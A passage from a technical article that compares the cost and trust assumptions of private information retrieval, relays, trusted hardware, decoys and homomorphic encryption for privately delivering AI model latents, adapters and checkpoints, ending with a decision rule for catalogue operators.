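Current checkpoints can be far larger than 16 GB. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) gives 1.4 TB for the weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Fetching them from two servers would cost $252 instead of $126, but anyone who can run K3 can probably afford the difference. aistack needed a machine with eight B300 GPUs to run it. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) reports a cost of $998 for 43 hours on eight B200s, or about $23 an hour, and a machine with eight B300s costs around 20% more to rent. The extra $126 would therefore pay for four or five hours of running the model.

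Padding is a bigger problem, because if K3 joined the catalogue of 16 GB checkpoints, every client would have to download at least 1.4 TB, 88 times what most of them want, unless the operator stopped hiding file sizes.

### When sending everything is cheaper

Sending the whole latent catalogue to one client costs the operator 39 cents, the same as answering 37,000 private queries. For the adapters, the break-even point is about 4,500 downloads per client with either scheme. For the checkpoints, it is about 500 with two servers and 750 with one. Hardly any client would want that many files, or have the 1 TB or 16 TB of free space needed to store the whole catalogue.

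When uploads are counted too, the break-even for the latents falls to about 6,000. The break-even depends on the catalogue's size. In SandwichPIR, for example, each query exchanges 176 KB plus 4 bytes for every record in the catalogue. The table gives the smallest catalogue of 32 KB latents for which private queries exchange less data than a full download.

| Latents each client fetches | Smallest catalogue | Size |
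|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 latents | 192 KB |
| 100 | 557 latents | 17 MB |
| 1,000 | 6,265 latents | 196 MB |
| 5,000 | 70,577 latents | 2.2 GB |
| 8,192 or more | none | – |

The last row has no answer because each record is 32 KB long, and 8,192 queries already contain 32 KB for every record in the catalogue.

A full copy also goes out of date. If 1% of the latents change every day, keeping the copy current takes as much communication as about 60 private queries a day.

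### Cheaper methods and whom they require users to trust

PIR also competes with methods that offer less privacy or require more trust. The table lists bytes sent per byte wanted, because bandwidth accounts for most of the cost when traffic is heavy.

| Method | Whom the user must trust | What the catalogue's operator learns about the choice | Bytes sent per byte wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | nobody | nothing | N, once per version |
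| PIR, one server | nobody, if the encryption holds | nothing | 1.24 to 3.5, plus a scan |
| PIR, two servers | the operators not to pool queries | nothing | 2, plus scans |
| Relay | the relay not to share addresses | the item, but not who wants it | 2 or 3 |
| Trusted hardware | the chip maker, the code and its configuration | nothing, if all of these work | 1 |
| Decoy requests | nobody | a short list that includes the item | 1 plus the number of decoys |

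*Caching.* A client can store popular latents in advance and look them up without contacting the server. Suppose 1% of the latents account for half of all requests. Sending that 1% transfers as much data as about 370 private queries, so caching reduces total communication after about 750 lookups. But if the client then queries the server only for the remaining latents, the server learns from every query that the client wants an unpopular one. Sending a dummy query whenever the latent is in the cache would hide this, but would also cancel the saving.

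Oblivious HTTP separates the user's identity from the request. The client encrypts the request for a gateway and sends it through a relay that a different organisation runs. The relay sees the client's network address but can't read the request. The gateway decrypts the request and passes it to the server without knowing the client's address. In the design that *Oblivious HTTP* (Thomson and Wood, 2024) describes, the server can't link requests to a client or tell that two of them came from the same one.

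Oblivious HTTP is already in wide use. Meunier's talk *Oblivious HTTP* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Mozilla and Meta among the companies with products that use it. In October, Cloudflare (2026) opened a closed beta of a gateway that customers can set up themselves. The gateway rejects requests that arrive through Cloudflare's own network, because Cloudflare would then hold both users' addresses and the contents of their requests (InfoQ, *Cloudflare’s OHTTP Gateway Refuses to Decrypt Requests That Arrive through Cloudflare*, 2026).

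For large files, a relay costs almost as much as two-server PIR, because both the server and the relay have to send every byte. At the same prices, an adapter costs 1.8 cents to download, or 2.7 cents if a third company runs the gateway. The main saving is that nobody has to keep the catalogue in memory or scan it, so a relay suits catalogues with little traffic. It is also easier to find a company to run a relay than one to run a second PIR server, because the relay needs no copy of the catalogue.

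The server still sees every item that clients request. If a company publishes an adapter for its own staff, a request for that adapter identifies the company even when the client's address is hidden. The IETF standard also warns that hiding the connection helps only applications that carry no state, such as cookies or a login, from one request to the next. A catalogue that sells adapters would therefore need anonymous tokens like Apple's in place of logins.

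According to Cloudflare's documentation, a relay sees the length of the messages. Adapters differ in size and the catalogue is public, so the relay could often identify an adapter from the number of bytes that pass through. It also knows the client's address, so it could then link the client to the adapter, which the arrangement was meant to prevent. The operator therefore has to pad the files, as with PIR.

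Some processors and GPUs, known as trusted hardware, can run code in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code. The client checks the attestation before sending an encrypted request (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). For a catalogue, the protected code would decrypt the requested index, read the record and encrypt it for the client.

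This adds almost nothing to the bandwidth, but the operator still controls the disks. If the code reads only the requested adapter, the operator can see which file it read. To hide this, the code has to scan the whole catalogue, keep the catalogue in protected memory, or use a method that disguises its reads.

Miller's review of services that run language models this way also shows how protection can fail even when the hardware works. In November, attackers breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, they used a control route that had no password to run their own code inside the protected area. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software involved, from 2025. Volunteers did most of the other checks, and four of their reviews missed a flaw in one service's encryption.

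*Decoys.* A client can request decoys along with the item it wants, then discard them. If it requests nine, the server can still narrow the choice to ten items, or fewer if some decoys are implausible. But the client could fetch only two decoys for the price of one private latent, and only one decoy for the price of a private adapter. Decoys save money mainly when traffic is too low to keep PIR servers busy.

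Decoys also fail when a client comes back for the same item, for example to get a new version. If the client picks nine new decoys from the 10,000 adapters each time, two requests have less than a 1% chance of sharing any item except the wanted one. A client can avoid this by always using the same decoys for the same item.

The operator can also accept a weaker privacy guarantee by letting the server learn which portion of the catalogue a request falls in, so that it searches only that portion. Chor and colleagues proposed this, and Apple's landmark search does something similar. With ten portions and a single server, the cost of server time per adapter falls from 0.88 cents to 0.09, but the total falls only from 2.0 cents to 1.2 because the reply is as long as before. With two servers, the saving is about a tenth of a cent, which is a poor return for revealing the portion.

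### Hiding only the sensitive part of a choice

A user may not mind revealing which item they chose if the choice reveals nothing about a sensitive attribute, such as illness or political views. Latent-variable PIR protects only that attribute. "Latent variable" is used in the statistical sense of a variable that isn't directly observed, and is unrelated to neural latents.

Samy, Attia and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-variable Private Information Retrieval*, give an example in which a client downloads one of three equally popular films without revealing its politics to the server. A viewer of the first film has a 10% chance of supporting the red party, a viewer of the second 90%, and a viewer of the third 50%. Before any request, the server's estimate is 50%. A client that wants the third film can request it openly, and a client that wants either of the others downloads both. The estimate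 stays at 50% in each case. The average download is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 5/3 films. To hide the film itself from a single server with perfect privacy, the client would have to download all three.

In general, every set of records that a client requests must imply the same probabilities for the attribute as the whole catalogue does. Suppose four of six films imply the same probabilities, and the other two share different ones. A request for two films from the larger group and one from the smaller keeps the catalogue's two-to-one ratio, so the client downloads three films instead of six. Samy and colleagues show that this approach doesn't reduce the download if no film's probabilities can be written as a weighted combination of the others'. This condition can't hold when there are more records than possible values of the attribute, as in all three catalogues here.

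For the adapters, suppose the sensitive attribute is an interest in medicine and 500 of the 10,000 adapters are medical. The catalogue could be divided into 500 fixed sets, each with one medical adapter and 19 others. A client would download a whole set of 2 GB for 18 cents, about nine times the cost of PIR. If half the adapters were medical, a set would need only two adapters and would cost 1.8 cents. That is slightly less than two-server PIR, and it would work with one ordinary file server. The method therefore costs more for rarer attributes, which are often the more sensitive ones.

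It also relies on assumptions that real catalogues may not meet. Samy and colleagues treat all records as equally popular. If the medical adapter in a set is far more popular than the other 19, the server can infer that the client probably wants it. The operator also has to decide in advance which attributes to protect, because a set that balances medical interest may still reveal the user's language.

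A user who names one portion of the catalogue and runs PIR within it, as Chor and colleagues describe, reveals less if the portions have similar contents. For example, if each of ten portions has the same share of medical adapters as the full catalogue, naming a portion doesn't reveal whether the user wants a medical adapter, and PIR hides which adapter they download from that portion.

### Combining anonymity with PIR

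Combining PIR, which hides what a client wants, with a relay, which hides who is asking, might let a single server use the fast arithmetic of multi-server schemes. In the XOR scheme, the client sends {1, 4} to one server and {1, 2, 4} to another. If thousands of clients instead sent both of their sets to the same server through a service that shuffled all the messages, the server might not be able to tell which sets belonged together.

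Ishai, Kelkar and colleagues show in *Information-Theoretic Single-Server PIR in the Shuffle Model* that splitting each query in two is not enough to keep the queries private. Suppose each query is one bit, which the client splits into two random bits that XOR to it. If every client asks for 1, each sends one 0 and one 1, so the server receives equal numbers of 0s and 1s. If every client asks for 0, each sends two equal bits, and the totals usually differ. The server can therefore learn something about the requests as a group.

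In one solution, the client first runs its request through a multi-server scheme, which turns it into several random-looking queries. It then splits each query and adds one random message as noise. The server stores the answers to all possible queries in advance, so it reads only part of its data for each request. The method protects privacy even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The shuffling service needs no copy of the database, but it must return the answers without revealing who gets them, and users have to trust it not to work with the server.

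The scheme needs too many clients to be practical for now. For a database of n entries, the proof of the basic version requires on the order of n⁵/ε⁸ clients, where ε limits how much the server can learn. With 131,072 entries and ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁴¹ clients, ignoring constants. Ishai and colleagues present the result as a proof that such schemes can exist, and suggest that shuffling might also reduce the overhead of ordinary single-server schemes by a constant factor.

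### Outputs that no server has stored

When the provider's model must compute the answer to a new prompt, the user can rely on attested hardware or send the prompt under homomorphic encryption. In *How Google is making private AI practical with homomorphic encryption*, Kun (2026) argues that such encryption turns the choice between privacy and features into a question of cost.

For language models, the overhead is still very high. On November 30, the company Belfort released Bel-0, a chatbot that runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports a speed of about two tokens (pieces of words) per second on eight B200 GPUs, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed as 1.7 tokens per second.

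At that speed, an answer of 100 tokens takes 59 seconds. If eight B200s cost $23 an hour, as in Vergnes's case, the answer costs 38 cents, the same as 36,000 private latents or 19 private adapters. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one GPU could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, which would cut the cost of the answer to 3.6 cents. Belfort plans to support sharing in 2027. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) describes Bel-0 as 70 times slower and cites a WIRED estimate that it costs about 600 times more.

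The preview has other limits:

- A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and a prompt and its answer together at most 513. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer.
- All users share one secret key, so anyone who obtains an encrypted message from the preview can read it. Belfort advises using only test data. Some testers have used their own keys.
- With individual keys, each user has to upload about 45 GB of key material once.
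- The server could run a different model from the one the user asked for, and the user would have no proof of it.

Llama 3.1 8B is openly available and is about 16 GB, the size of one record in the checkpoint catalogue. Downloading it takes about a third as much data as uploading the keys. A user with a suitable computer can then run the model and keep the prompts completely private. If choosing a popular model reveals nothing sensitive, the user can download it without private information retrieval. Homomorphic inference makes more sense when the provider won't release the model or the user's device can't run it, but the models that devices can't run are also the slowest to run under encryption.

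Computing on encrypted data is more practical for smaller models. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) reports that a small network for detecting card fraud takes 2 seconds on a processor with encrypted data, compared with 0.5 milliseconds with unencrypted data. A recommendation model takes five minutes on one processor thread and about half a second on a GPU, compared with 10 milliseconds on unencrypted data. Even at $1.80 per GPU-hour, a million recommendations at half a second each cost $250. In Lam and colleagues' system, phones fetched only the embeddings privately and ran the rest of the model themselves, and a GPU supported hundreds to many thousands of recommendations per second. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it favours PIR when most of the model fits on the phone.

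Attested hardware avoids homomorphic arithmetic because the model runs on unencrypted data inside the protected area, so it can serve much larger models. Miller reports that OpenAI is testing it. Users have to trust the hardware and its configuration, as they would when using it for a catalogue.

### A rule for choosing

An operator can work through these questions in order.

1. *Does the item already exist?* If not, run the model on the user's device if it fits there. If it doesn't, use attested hardware. Homomorphic encryption is worth considering for small models, or for short texts that can wait and that the user would not trust to any hardware.
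2. *Can clients take everything?* Send the whole catalogue if it is smaller than about 200 MB and clients will fetch a thousand items or more. Do the same with a catalogue of a few gigabytes if each client will fetch more than about 6,000 items and the contents rarely change.
3. *Is it enough to hide who is asking?* If the items themselves don't identify users, a relay with padded files works at any level of traffic. Users have to trust the relay and the server not to share what they know.
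4. *Are the records tens of kilobytes long?* Single-server PIR is affordable at almost any level of traffic and needs no second operator. Processor cores are the cheaper choice up to about three million queries a day for a 4 GB catalogue, and GPUs above that.
5. *Are the records long files?* PIR costs about twice as much as open delivery or less, but only with enough traffic to pay for the memory. With two servers, that means at least 17,000 downloads a day for the adapters or 1,700 for the checkpoints. If no independent organisation will run the second server, a single server costs about the same per adapter and less per checkpoint, but needs roughly three times as much traffic. With less traffic than this, most of the money pays for idle machines, and a relay or attested hardware costs far less if users accept the trust it requires.
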